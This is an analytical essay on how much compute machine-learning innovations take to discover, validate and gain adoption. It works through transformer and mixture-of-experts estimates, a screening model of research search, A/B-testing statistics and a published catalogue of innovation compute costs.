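# Discovery, validation and recognition: the separate compute costs of an AI innovation

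## Three costs of one innovation: trying it, proving it and persuading others

Progress in machine learning comes from training models with more computation and from finding better methods, such as a new network design or a more efficient way to use a chip's memory. Before a new method saves any computation, somebody has to use computation to try it, to show that it beats the best existing method, and to convince the people who train the largest models to adopt it. The computation these steps require can differ by a factor of thousands or more, and people who argue about how much computation a great innovation needs often have different steps in mind.

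Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported on a study of language models by a team at the University of Chicago and concluded that the largest advances had needed large amounts of computation "to develop and validate". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that this was false. The study's three largest advances were the transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), mixture of experts (a network that sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks) and multi-query attention (a change that makes a finished model cheaper to run). Greenblatt said researchers had first developed all three with about 10^19 arithmetic operations. He equated that with an hour on one H100, a data-centre chip made by NVIDIA, and said it was about ten million times less computation than the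 largest training runs of 2025 used.

Josephson and Greenblatt can both be right, because they were describing different steps. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which rests on a review of past innovations and a small retraining experiment, sorts innovations by whether their benefit depends on scale. It classifies them by where the main benefits "are validated and fully realized", and Sanderson and colleagues add that researchers may often first identify a scale-dependent innovation in smaller experiments, which is nearly Greenblatt's point. If "develop" means getting an idea to work for the first time, Josephson's sentence is wrong about his own three examples. It may still be right if "develop" is replaced with "validate", but Greenblatt would probably disagree with that too, since he suspects that researchers could have done most of the validation with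 small runs and careful extrapolation.

### The terms

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Hardware speed is measured in FLOP/s. An experiment can use little compute in total and still need powerful hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists a method for spreading a model's memory over many chips. Testing it took a negligible number of operations, but on hardware capable of 5e16 FLOP/s. A laboratory that cannot afford such hardware cannot make up for it by running a smaller machine for longer.

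The discovery cost of an idea is the compute used to try it for the first time and see a sign that it works. The sign can be weak, such as a slightly lower error on one small dataset.

Validation cost is the compute needed to show that the idea beats well-tuned baselines and keeps doing so as models grow. A baseline is an existing method used for comparison. Every training method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training and tune by trial. A new method with well-tuned settings can beat an old one with poorly tuned settings even if it is no better. Tuning both methods fairly takes a lot of compute, since trying ten settings for each method at four model sizes requires eighty training runs.

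Recognition cost is the compute used in the demonstration that persuades others to build the idea into their largest models. A sound comparison between small models may not persuade anyone, and one impressive large model may persuade everyone without any fair comparison.

Validation would be cheap if small runs predicted large ones, and the tool for such prediction is the scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute. A common form is

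L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the error (the "loss"), C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of runs. To compare two methods, they train each at several small sizes, fit a curve to each, and extend both curves to the size that interests them. Developers rely on this kind of forecast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing as chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, calls loss "an excellent research tool" for predicting how strong a model will be after its first and main stage of training.

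The horizontal gap between two such curves is the compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Sanderson and colleagues write it as C_b / C_e, where C_b is the baseline's compute and C_e is the more efficient method's compute at the same performance. If the gap widens or narrows as compute grows, the innovation is scale-dependent. Such an innovation can perform worse than the baseline in a small model and far better in a large one, so even a well-run small experiment can reject it.

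A frontier run, finally, is the training of one of the largest models of its time. The research institute Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if its training compute was among the five highest when it came out. Epoch puts the 2025 model Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures that give nearly 1e27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best models don't always come from the largest runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 1e26 FLOP, according to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026, in Chinese).

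### What the transformer cost

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the original transformer paper, illustrates the three costs. The team trained its models on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs, taking 12 hours for the base model and three and a half days for the big one. They estimated the training compute by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed sustained rate of 9.5e12 FLOP/s per GPU. This gave 3.3e18 FLOP for the base model and 2.3e19 FLOP for the big one.

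The test was translation, scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. From English to German, the big model scored 28.4, against 26.36 for the best earlier system, a group of convolutional networks whose predictions were combined. From English to French, it scored 41.8, against 41.29 for the earlier system, which had taken 1.2e21 FLOP to train, about fifty times as much as the big model.

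Sanderson and colleagues take their compute-equivalent gain for the transformer, 20 to 50, from these comparisons. The estimate is a bit high because it compares the transformer with voting groups, which use several times the compute of a single network. Against the best earlier single systems in the same table, the ratio is five or six, which is a lower bound because the transformer also translated better. The evidence for the largest gain on their list comes from runs of around 1e19 FLOP. Runs of that size were enough to show that the transformer was good at translation, but not whether it would keep its advantage in models a thousand times larger. The largest model in the 2017 experiments had 213 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

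Barnett estimates that all the models in the paper together took 4e19 FLOP, but by the paper's own estimate, the two big runs alone, one per language pair, took 4.6e19. The difference probably comes from the estimation methods. A common rule of thumb counts about six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). By that rule, a big run takes roughly 1e19 FLOP, and two of them plus the twenty or so smaller variants in the paper add up to about 4e19. Estimates of this kind are accurate only to within a factor of about two.

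Most of the 4e19 went to validation, or to the first part of it. It was used to train the models that were compared with rivals and the variants that showed which parts of the design mattered. It doesn't include the compute used to train the rivals, because Vaswani and colleagues compared their scores with ones other teams had already published. It also leaves out discovery. A note on the paper's first page credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word after another, and Niki Parmar with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants". The first sign that the idea worked came from one of those unreported runs. That run probably used less compute than anything in the paper, and Greenblatt guesses that the first successes took 5 to 100 times less compute than the published runs.

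### Checking the small numbers

The estimate of an hour on an H100 is too short. NVIDIA gives the chip's throughput for matrix multiplication, in one common number format, as one petaflop, or 1e15 FLOP/s. At that rate, 1e19 FLOP would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, and no training run holds the peak rate throughout. In the mixture-of-experts paper, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), the new language models in the main comparison ran at 0.74 to 1.56 teraflops per chip (a teraflop here is 1e12 FLOP/s), or 17 to 36 per cent of the 4.29 teraflops the manufacturer claimed. An H100 working at those fractions of its peak would need between seven and a half and sixteen hours. The correction hardly matters beside a factor of ten million.

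The figure of 1e19 FLOP is better supported, as long as it refers to one run. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, introduced multi-query attention with language models of 192 million parameters, each of which took about three hours to train on a 32-core cluster of Google's TPU chips. The six-operations rule gives 1e19 FLOP for each of these and about 4e18 for each of his translation models. But he trained fourteen models for the paper, which together took nearly 1e20 FLOP. The speedup he wanted was apparent immediately, as the part of the model that writes out the translation took 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46, with slightly lower quality.

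The spread is wider for mixture of experts. The least compute-intensive of the new language models to beat the best published result, at equal passes over the data, ran for 15 hours on 16 chips, or about 6e17 FLOP at its measured rate. The longest English-to-French run took six days on 64 chips, and Vaswani and colleagues estimated its compute at 1.2e20 FLOP. These runs come from the same paper but differ in compute by a factor of nearly 200, so a figure for the compute behind mixture of experts could fall almost anywhere between them.

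Whether an experiment counts as tiny also depends on what it is compared with. Greenblatt compared runs from 2017 and 2019 with the frontier of 2025. By the standards of its own time, few people would call the big transformer run a toy, since it used about 2 per cent of the compute of the largest translation system in its paper's table, and about 15 per cent of that of the largest single network. Josephson notes that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are likewise small next to a full frontier run today, yet far beyond what independent researchers can afford. Discovery gets easier every year if good ideas need a fixed absolute amount of compute, but not if they need a fixed share of the frontier. The three papers are consistent with either possibility.

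### Used and required

All of these figures measure the compute that researchers used. Nobody can observe the compute that an innovation required, which is the least with which a competent team could have found the idea and had good reason to believe in it. Barnett notes that his totals are lower bounds on the compute used, because published papers leave out failed trials and early explorations, but not on the compute required, because researchers with less compute would probably have used it more sparingly. For instance, Vaswani and colleagues trained a variant with a different way of marking word positions and found almost no difference, and their 2017 result would have stood without that run.

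Required compute also depends on what the team already knows. Someone who has read the transformer paper can reproduce the first sign of success with one twelve-hour run on the same machine. The 2017 team did not know which of its many variants were worth running, so it spent compute on the others too. The compute used by one successful experiment is therefore a poor guide to the compute used by the whole search, and the gap depends on how many ideas fail for each one that works.

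### Who pays for the flagship run

Recognition is the hardest of the three costs to measure, because the demonstration that persuades people is usually a large model that somebody wanted anyway. Suppose a laboratory uses 1e24 FLOP to test a new idea, then builds the idea into a planned run of 1e26 FLOP. The model succeeds and competitors copy the idea. We could attribute the whole run's compute to the idea, because the run persuaded the competitors, or only the compute used for the tests, because the laboratory would have trained a model of that size regardless. The two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, and no further fact about the run would settle which one to use.

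The second bookkeeper is closer to the truth about what holds progress back. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so developers keep doing flagship runs whichever ideas go into them. Some ideas can even be adopted without waiting for a new run. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted existing models to multi-query attention with 5 per cent of the original training compute.

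The second bookkeeper leaves out the risk. If an untried idea has a 5 per cent chance of spoiling a run of 1e26 FLOP, the expected loss is 5e24 FLOP, five times the compute used for the tests in the example. Laboratories devote a lot of compute to trials beforehand for this reason. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on an AI news site, quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". The large spending is worthwhile only then. These trials serve as both validation and recognition, so dividing their compute between the two would be artificial.

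In a closed laboratory, a researcher may need to persuade only a handful of colleagues. In Air Street Press's interview *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Anthropic researcher describes how experiments that survive scrutiny go up to the people who decide on the big training runs. Nothing in that process has to become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see what happens inside these labs, and Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share their loss data. An idea may therefore gain recognition in one company years before anyone outside hears of it, and two companies may each spend compute convincing themselves of the same thing.

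### Why the stage matters

Josephson raised the question because of a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software quickly while the stock of chips stays the same. Such systems could propose ideas far faster than people do, but they would still have to test them on the same chips. The compute of one 1e26 FLOP run would be enough for ten million trials at 1e19 FLOP each, but only a hundred tests at 1e24 FLOP, or 1 per cent of that run's size. Economic models of research with fixed compute depend heavily on which of these two amounts an improvement normally takes. Greenblatt's evidence concerns the smaller amount. He and Josephson disagree about whether small trials can stand in for the larger tests if researchers extrapolate with care.

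## A model of the search: why one success costs more than its first experiment

Greenblatt's figure of 1e19 FLOP is for an experiment that worked, but a laboratory also uses compute on experiments that fail. A simple screening model shows how much compute the failures can add. Its inputs are invented round numbers, so its results are only illustrative.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 ideas, of which 10 would help in the largest models. They give every idea a small test that uses 1e19 FLOP. The test passes 80 per cent of the ideas that would help and 10 per cent of the rest. Every idea that passes gets a large test, which uses 1e22 FLOP and, for simplicity, is always right.

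Eight winners and 99 of the other 990 ideas pass the small test, so 107 ideas get the large test. The thousand small tests use 1e22 FLOP, or 1.25e21 for each of the eight winners found. The 107 large tests use 1.07e24 FLOP, or about 1.3e23 per winner. One success therefore takes about 13,500 times as much compute as its first experiment.

Small tests make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Nearly all the rest goes on large tests of ideas that turn out to be useless, about twelve of them for each winner. In symbols, the compute per winner found is

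c/(p·s) + C · [1 + (1 − p)·f/(p·s)]

where c and C are the costs of a small and a large test, p is the share of ideas that are winners, s is the share of winners that pass the small test, and f is the share of the rest that pass it. The first term is the discovery cost with the failures included, and the second is the validation cost.

The whole search still takes only about 1 per cent of the compute of a 1e26 FLOP frontier run, assuming 1e22 FLOP is enough for a convincing test. If each test needs 1e24 FLOP, the 107 large tests together use more compute than the frontier run they are meant to improve.

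### Better small tests

The table changes one input at a time. The last column adds small and large tests together.

| Change to the model | Ideas given a large test | Share that are real | Winners found | FLOP per winner found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 7.5% | 8 | 1.35e23 |
| Small test passes 1% of the rest, not 10% | 18 | 45% | 8 | 2.4e22 |
| Small test passes every winner | 109 | 9% | 10 | 1.1e23 |
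| No small test | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1e24 |
| 100 winners among the 1,000 ideas | 170 | 47% | 80 | 2.1e22 |
| 1 winner among the 1,000 ideas | 101 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 1.3e24 |

Cutting the false-pass rate from 10 to 1 per cent reduces the validation compute per winner sixfold. This saves 8.9e23 FLOP of large tests, so each small test could use about 90 times as much compute before the saving disappeared. A small test that never misses a winner saves less than a fifth of the total compute, though it finds two more winners.

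Some improvements take almost no extra compute. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how often the better of two small language models, trained on different data, matches the better of two large ones. Models with 150 million parameters picked the right data for models with a billion parameters 77.0 per cent of the time when judged by the usual benchmark scores, such as the share of questions answered correctly. The figure rose to 83.7 per cent when the researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to the correct answer. This probability changes smoothly, whereas a small model may get nearly every hard question wrong whichever data it was trained on. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints (copies of the model saved late in training) also raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in a comparison that used even smaller models.

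Changing the training settings can also make a small test more accurate without a larger model. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), dataset rankings from small models trained at standard learning rates had a correlation below 0.75 with the rankings from large models. With much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. These correlations don't give a false-pass rate.

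### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Across the thousand tests in the original version of the model, 80 per cent of winners looked good at small scale, but only 7.5 per cent of the ideas that looked good at small scale were winners. The gap is large because useless ideas outnumber winners 99 to 1, so even a modest rate of false passes produces far more false passes than true ones.

The first probability, that a successful innovation had worked in a small run, can be estimated by checking a list of famous innovations. A researcher with a promising small result needs the second, the probability that such a result will lead to a success. Greenblatt's three examples are evidence only about the first, because they would look the same even if twelve out of thirteen promising ideas came to nothing.

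They are biased evidence even about the first. In the model, a laboratory only runs large tests on ideas that passed small ones, so every winner it finds has passed a small test. Its history would show a pass rate of 100 per cent for winners. The true rate is 80 per cent, because the laboratory rejected two winners after their small tests and never learned that they worked. Reading more papers about successful methods doesn't correct this survivorship bias.

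The same arithmetic applies to companies that test changes to their websites. In an A/B test, a site randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page and compares how the two groups behave. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) put the median success rate of such tests at 10 per cent across several organisations. They calculate that at this rate 22 per cent of significant positive results are false, even if the tests detect 80 per cent of real improvements and use the usual 5 per cent threshold. (Only half of the 5 per cent counts here, because the other half covers false results that show a decline.) If only 1 per cent of changes worked, as in the screening model, about 76 per cent of significant positive results would be false.

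### The best of many noisy results

The model treats a test as pass or fail. Real tests give a score, and researchers pursue the ideas that score highest. A high score can come from a good idea or from good luck, and the more ideas researchers test, the more luck the top score is likely to include.

Chance differences between training runs can be large. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 datasets and repeated the runs with different random starting values and data orders. For some datasets, the standard deviation between repeats of a billion-parameter model reached 2 percentage points of accuracy on most tasks. If a researcher tries 100 variants that have no effect, with noise of that size, the best one will appear to gain 5 points on average, because the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

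How much of such a gain should one believe? Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, give the standard answer for the case where the quality of ideas itself follows a bell curve. The best estimate is a weighted average of the test result and the mean quality of all ideas, and the weight on the result is

s² / (s² + noise²)

where s (here) is the standard deviation of true quality. If true gains average zero and vary by half a point, and the noise is 2 points, the weight is about 6 per cent. The 5-point gain shrinks to 0.3.

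Kohavi and colleagues retested one such result, an earlier paper's report that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55 per cent in a test with 919 visits. They repeated the comparison on three large sites with more than 7 million users and found a combined gain of 0.21 per cent, which they could not distinguish from zero. A test of 919 visits is so noisy that a modest real improvement can reach significance only with a lot of luck. If the true gain had been 2 per cent, a significant result in that test would have overstated it by a factor of about 28 on average.

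Fresh runs remove this bias if researchers judge the leading ideas only on the new results. In the screening model, repeating the small test on all 107 survivors takes 1.07e21 FLOP, about a tenth of one large test. If all 99 false passes were due to luck, only 10 would pass again. The compute per winner drops to 2.7e22 FLOP, although the repeat also loses one or two real winners.

Repeating the small test doesn't catch the other kind of false pass, an idea that really helps small models but stops helping larger ones, because such an idea would pass every time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a possible example, a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps at low compute but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

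### Gains that start below the noise

The opposite case is an idea whose advantage grows with compute. Forethought argues that such ideas become easier to discover as experiments get larger, because a bigger advantage is easier to detect against a baseline with very well-tuned hyperparameters. A small experiment might therefore miss one.

Under the scaling law L(C) = E + A · C^(−α), a compute-equivalent gain of g multiplies the reducible part of the loss (everything above the floor E) by g^(−α). Suppose α = 0.05 and a method has a gain of 1.1 at 1e19 FLOP, 2 at 1e22 and 3.6 at 1e25. It lowers the reducible loss by 0.5 per cent in the smallest run, 3.4 per cent in the middle one and 6.2 per cent in the largest. If a slightly wrong learning rate can shift the reducible loss by 1 per cent, researchers can't detect the gain in the smallest run without tuning both methods very carefully. In a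 single pair of runs, the worse method could easily get the lower loss.

Suppose half the winners in the screening model are like this and pass the small test no more often than useless ideas do. The expected number of winners found falls from 8 to 4.5, and the compute per winner rises to 2.3e23. Compute per winner less than doubles, so the larger loss is the winning ideas that the small test rejects. Replaying known innovations at several scales is one way to measure how fast real gains grow.

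Researchers can't determine from small runs whether this is happening. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats the small model as a proxy for the large one. Enough repeated runs will establish how a change affects the proxy. That the change affects the large model in the same way is a separate assumption, which researchers can check only by training something larger. The assumption sometimes holds very well. The paper cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousand times less compute, the same ratio as between the two tests in the screening model. It also cites many cases where prediction failed, especially when other parts of the training method changed.

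### Testing in stages

A laboratory can add a middle test between the 1e19 and 1e22 FLOP tests, for example at 3e20 FLOP, and run the largest test only on ideas that pass. If the middle test has the same pass rates as the small one, and its errors are independent of the first round's, it cuts 107 ideas to about 16. The search then finds 6.4 winners on average instead of 8, but the compute per winner falls by more than three quarters, from 1.35e23 to 3.2e22 FLOP. Repeating the small test takes slightly less compute per winner, but a middle test can also reject ideas whose benefit fades with size.

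Software for tuning hyperparameters has automated this procedure. In successive halving, a program gives every candidate the same small budget, discards the worse half, gives the rest more, and repeats until one is left. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) calls the budget levels "rungs" and describes a version that promotes a good candidate to the next rung without waiting for the others to finish.

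The user has to decide how many candidates to start with. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) points out that a fixed budget can cover many short trials or a few long ones, and that the better choice depends on how soon good candidates can be told apart from bad ones. Many short trials work better if most candidates are poor and this shows early. But if candidates are close in quality or slow to improve, short trials mostly measure noise.

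Since the user seldom knows which case applies, Li and colleagues have their program try several splits. Suppose a candidate may get at most 81 units of compute, and the program discards two-thirds of the candidates at each rung. At one extreme, a group starts with 81 candidates on 1 unit each, and at the other, a group gives 5 candidates the full 81 units and discards none early. The program uses roughly the same amount of compute on each group. Some of that compute is bound to be wasted, but a candidate that improves slowly has a chance in the groups that discard fewer candidates early.

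Successive halving without this hedge can do worse than choosing at random. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) plotted error against the number of training examples for 24 standard learning methods on tables of data, and picked out five whose curves often crossed. Starting from 16 examples, successive halving failed to choose either of the best two of the five in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent for a random pick. It did worse because the methods that led with 16 examples tended to be the ones that others later overtook. Starting from 59 examples helped a good deal. With five methods whose curves rarely crossed, halving almost always chose the best or the runner-up.

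These were mostly classical methods on small datasets, so the 80 per cent figure can't be carried over to language models, but the mechanism still applies. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) notes that successive halving implicitly assumes that a discarded curve would never have crossed the surviving ones. An innovation whose gain grows with compute breaks this assumption, and a lower first rung makes the problem worse.

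### Judgment as a free first filter

Researchers don't choose which ideas to test at random. They reject most of them beforehand, some after a few minutes' thought and others because a colleague tried something similar last year. This filtering takes time and experience but no FLOP, so it doesn't appear in any estimate of compute.

Suppose researchers can narrow the 1,000 ideas to 200 and keep 8 of the 10 winners. The share of winners among the ideas they test rises from 1 to 4 per cent. About 26 ideas pass the small test, a quarter of them real winners, and the compute per winner drops to 4e22 FLOP, less than a third of the original figure. Two groups with identical chips could differ this much because one is better at choosing which ideas to test. The filter also discards two winners, and these losses are harder to notice than those from a failed test, because an idea rejected before testing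 leaves no result to re-examine.

People who run many experiments tend to be modest about their judgment. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) quotes a tenet of the experimenters at Microsoft's search engine Bing that "we are poor at assessing the value of ideas". Bing's staff still sorted proposals before testing them. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that Bing could run 20 per cent more experiments without this step, and that profits would rise almost in proportion to the number of ideas tested.

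### When many cheap tests are best

That advice depends on how much ideas differ in value. In the screening model, all winners are equally valuable. But if one of the ten is the transformer and the others are small refinements, the screen's value depends mostly on whether the transformer is among the eight that pass.

Azevedo and colleagues study a firm that divides a fixed number of users among tests of its ideas. The average idea does harm, so the firm adopts an idea only if its test result is good enough. The noise in a test with n users has a standard deviation of σ/√n. In the far tail, the density of ideas with quality δ falls as δ^(−(t+1)). A smaller t means a thicker tail, so extreme successes and failures are more common.

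Their informal derivation goes like this. A firm running small tests adopts only ideas that score, say, five standard errors above average, so it almost certainly catches any idea whose true quality exceeds seven. The value of testing one idea is then roughly the total value of ideas above 7σ/√n. Integrating δ times the density from that point upwards gives

value of one test ∝ n^((t−1)/2)

and the value of one more user is proportional to n^((t−3)/2). The dividing line is t = 3. With t = 2, the value of a test grows as √n, so spreading the same users over four times as many ideas doubles the total. With t = 5 it grows as n², and the same spreading cuts the total to a quarter. In the first case most of the value is in a few enormous successes that even a crude test can't miss. In the second, a crude test almost never gives enough reason to change a decision.

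From 1,505 experiments at Bing, the researchers estimated a tail parameter between 1 and 2, well inside the range that favours many small tests. They warn against applying this estimate to newer products or other fields.

Even with thin tails, a firm can do better with many small tests than with a few large ones. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) considers a firm with 250 million users, far more ideas than it currently tests, and no cost for running a test. The firm should run several orders of magnitude more tests than is usual, even when the quality of its ideas follows a bell curve. This is compatible with thin tails favouring a few large tests in other cases, because the value of adding users depends on the size of the test. With a bell curve, the first few users are worth almost nothing, and each further user adds more than the last until a turning point, after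 which each adds less. In a numerical example by Azevedo and colleagues, a chain of 1,000 shops reaches the turning point at 18 shops. A firm whose tests are far larger than the turning point gains by splitting them up until they approach that size. With thick enough tails, tests have no such minimum size.

The argument supports running many small experiments in machine learning, since a field that produced the transformer probably has thick tails. But it holds only for ideas whose small-scale gain reflects their large-scale gain. Adding users to a website test only reduces noise, whereas adding compute to a training run also changes what is being tested, so a small model may not be a fair sample of a large one. If the greatest innovations are the ones whose gains start near zero, running more small tests will not find them, however thick the tail.

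### What the model needs from outside

With one winner per thousand ideas, the compute per success in the search model is about 130,000 times that of the first experiment. With a hundred winners per thousand, it is about 2,100 times. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either figure, and the pass rates are just as uncertain. DataDecide provides a partial measurement. Small models picked the better of two datasets for a billion-parameter model in about 80 per cent of comparisons, and accuracy rose with the compute used for the test. This measures something different from the 80 per cent in the search model, because random guessing would get half of those comparisons right and every dataset had to win or lose against another.

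A laboratory that records its large tests can learn one of the two probabilities, the share of promising ideas that turn out to be winners. To learn the other, the share of winners that looked promising, it would have to run large tests on ideas that failed small ones. In the model, 893 ideas fail the small test, and two of them are winners. Running large tests on a random 100 of these would take 1e24 FLOP, nearly as much as the whole search, and would find about 0.2 winners on average.

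## What research papers report spending

The screening model used invented inputs. Published papers give real figures for one of those inputs, the compute used in experiments that worked. Barnett's catalogue of these figures has 36 entries and is the source of the transformer's 4e19 FLOP. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, calls the paper presenting the catalogue "some initial work".

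He began with two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and traced both back through the earlier versions they built on. He catalogued an innovation if the developers had used it in pretraining (the first and main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) or had cited it as the inspiration for something they used. This rule excludes much-cited ideas that nobody adopted, but it also means the catalogue contains only successes. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and five of the 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

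For each innovation, Barnett estimated the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it and added up the estimates. Hardware capacity is the number of chips times the speed of each. Papers often omit the number of chips, so only 23 of the 36 entries have a capacity figure, and none of the eight from 2024 does. Seven entries show the range.

| Innovation | Year | What it changes | FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
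|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | The splitting of text into tokens | 9.0e18 | 23 |
| AdamW | 2017 | The rule for adjusting parameters | 1.8e19 | 329 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | A function inside each layer | 5.6e20 | 1,440 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | The division of training among chips | Negligible | 479,232 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | The use of a chip's memory | 6.2e20 | 2,540 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | The number and size of experts | 1.2e23 | Not known |
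| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | The number of tokens predicted at once | 3.9e23 | Not known |

Nine entries used negligible compute. The other 27 range from 2e18 to 3.9e23 FLOP, a factor of about 200,000, and the median is 2.8e21. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3e24 FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token, which is about 1,200 times the median entry.

### Many chips, few operations

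Eight of the nine negligible entries are ways of doing the same calculation faster or with less memory. PTD-P, for example, divides the training of one model among many chips in three ways at once. Apart from rounding, the resulting model is the same as if a single, sufficiently large chip had trained it, so researchers don't have to finish the training to find out whether the model will be good. They run a few training steps, check the arithmetic and measure the speed. They still need hundreds or thousands of chips, because the speed depends on how quickly that many can pass data to one another, which a test on eight chips wouldn't show. The median capacity for these eight entries is about 33,000 TFLOP/s, equivalent to 33 H100s, compared with 1,440 TFLOP/s for the other 15 entries that have a figure.

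Compute that is "negligible" for one paper can exceed another paper's total. Ten minutes at half of PTD-P's listed speed would use 1.4e20 FLOP, more than three times the total for the transformer paper. Some of these tests may well have used more compute than entries Barnett counts.

A method that changes the results of calculations even slightly has to be tested in real training runs. FlashAttention gives the same output as standard attention, and its entry is 6.2e20 FLOP. FP8-LM (2023) stores and multiplies many of the numbers in training with only 8 bits each. Rounding errors could build up over a long run, and researchers can only rule that out with long runs, which is probably why its entry is 1.1e23 FLOP.

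Some methods have large totals even though they leave the mathematics unchanged. The catalogue lists tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across chips, at 7e22 FLOP because the method's inventors also trained models with billions of parameters. Those training runs helped persuade people, but the method would have been just as correct without them.

### Which cost the totals measure

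The compute listed in the DeepSeekMoE entry could easily be mistaken for the compute used to discover the design. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) changed the mixture-of-experts design by splitting each expert into smaller ones and keeping one or more of them always active. They started with models of 2 billion parameters, about 0.3 billion of them active for any given token, and trained them on 100 billion tokens. The new design reached a loss of 1.808, against 1.867 for GShard, the strongest existing design they tried at that size. It also matched a version of GShard with experts one and a half times as large. Each of the small mixture-of-experts runs took up to about 2e20 FLOP.

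Dai and colleagues then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and three models of about 140 billion parameters on 245 billion tokens each. By the six-operations rule, these four runs took 1.16e23 FLOP, about 97 per cent of Barnett's total. That total is about 600 times the compute of the first reported run that showed the idea working. Almost all of this compute went to validation, though part of it arguably also went to recognition, since the 16-billion-parameter model was released publicly.

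Most of the older entries contain no such large runs. Barnett notes that only some of the papers validate their idea at scale, and that follow-up work often does so later. The entries also leave out the research that an idea builds on. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (the 2015 paper on byte-pair encoding) adapted a 1994 data compression method to split words. Its 9e18 FLOP was used for translation models, so the figure excludes the work of inventing the algorithm and of showing that it suits general language models.

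AdamW is similar. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) included experiments on classifying images 32 pixels wide. Its acknowledgements list people who had implemented the method in PyTorch, TensorFlow and other libraries, so this kind of adoption needed code and hardly any compute. Whoever then tried AdamW on large language models did the testing that mattered for Llama 3, and the entry includes none of that testing.

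Authors sometimes mention experiments that they don't report in their papers, so the totals omit them too. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) taught models to fill gaps in a text by moving a passage from the middle of a document to the end. They say that preliminary experiments, "not reported here", suggested that one choice about the training loss was crucial. Barnett proposes interviewing researchers to learn how much compute such work takes. Company accounts give a rough idea of the amount for whole firms, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on them.

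So the totals, besides being lower bounds on the compute used, mix discovery with however much validation each team chose to publish.

### Ideas that DeepSeek tested again

Two innovations appear in the catalogue twice, once for the original paper and once for DeepSeek's later work. These pairs come closest to a separate measure of validation.

For fill-in-the-middle, the original entry is 6.6e22 FLOP. Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the method, on code and again on ordinary text. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, and the four largest runs account for a quarter of the total. Rearranging half the documents did not harm ordinary left-to-right prediction at any size. But versions of the method with nearly the same loss had very different success rates at writing working code, so comparing losses alone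 would have missed an important difference.

The second entry, 8.6e22 operations, is misleading as a measure of validation compute. It equals the compute used to train a small coding model released in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), at six operations per token for each of 2.4 billion active parameters, over 6 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* used fill-in-the-middle for that model but not for the larger one in the same release. Because the two models also differ in size, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fill-in-the-middle.

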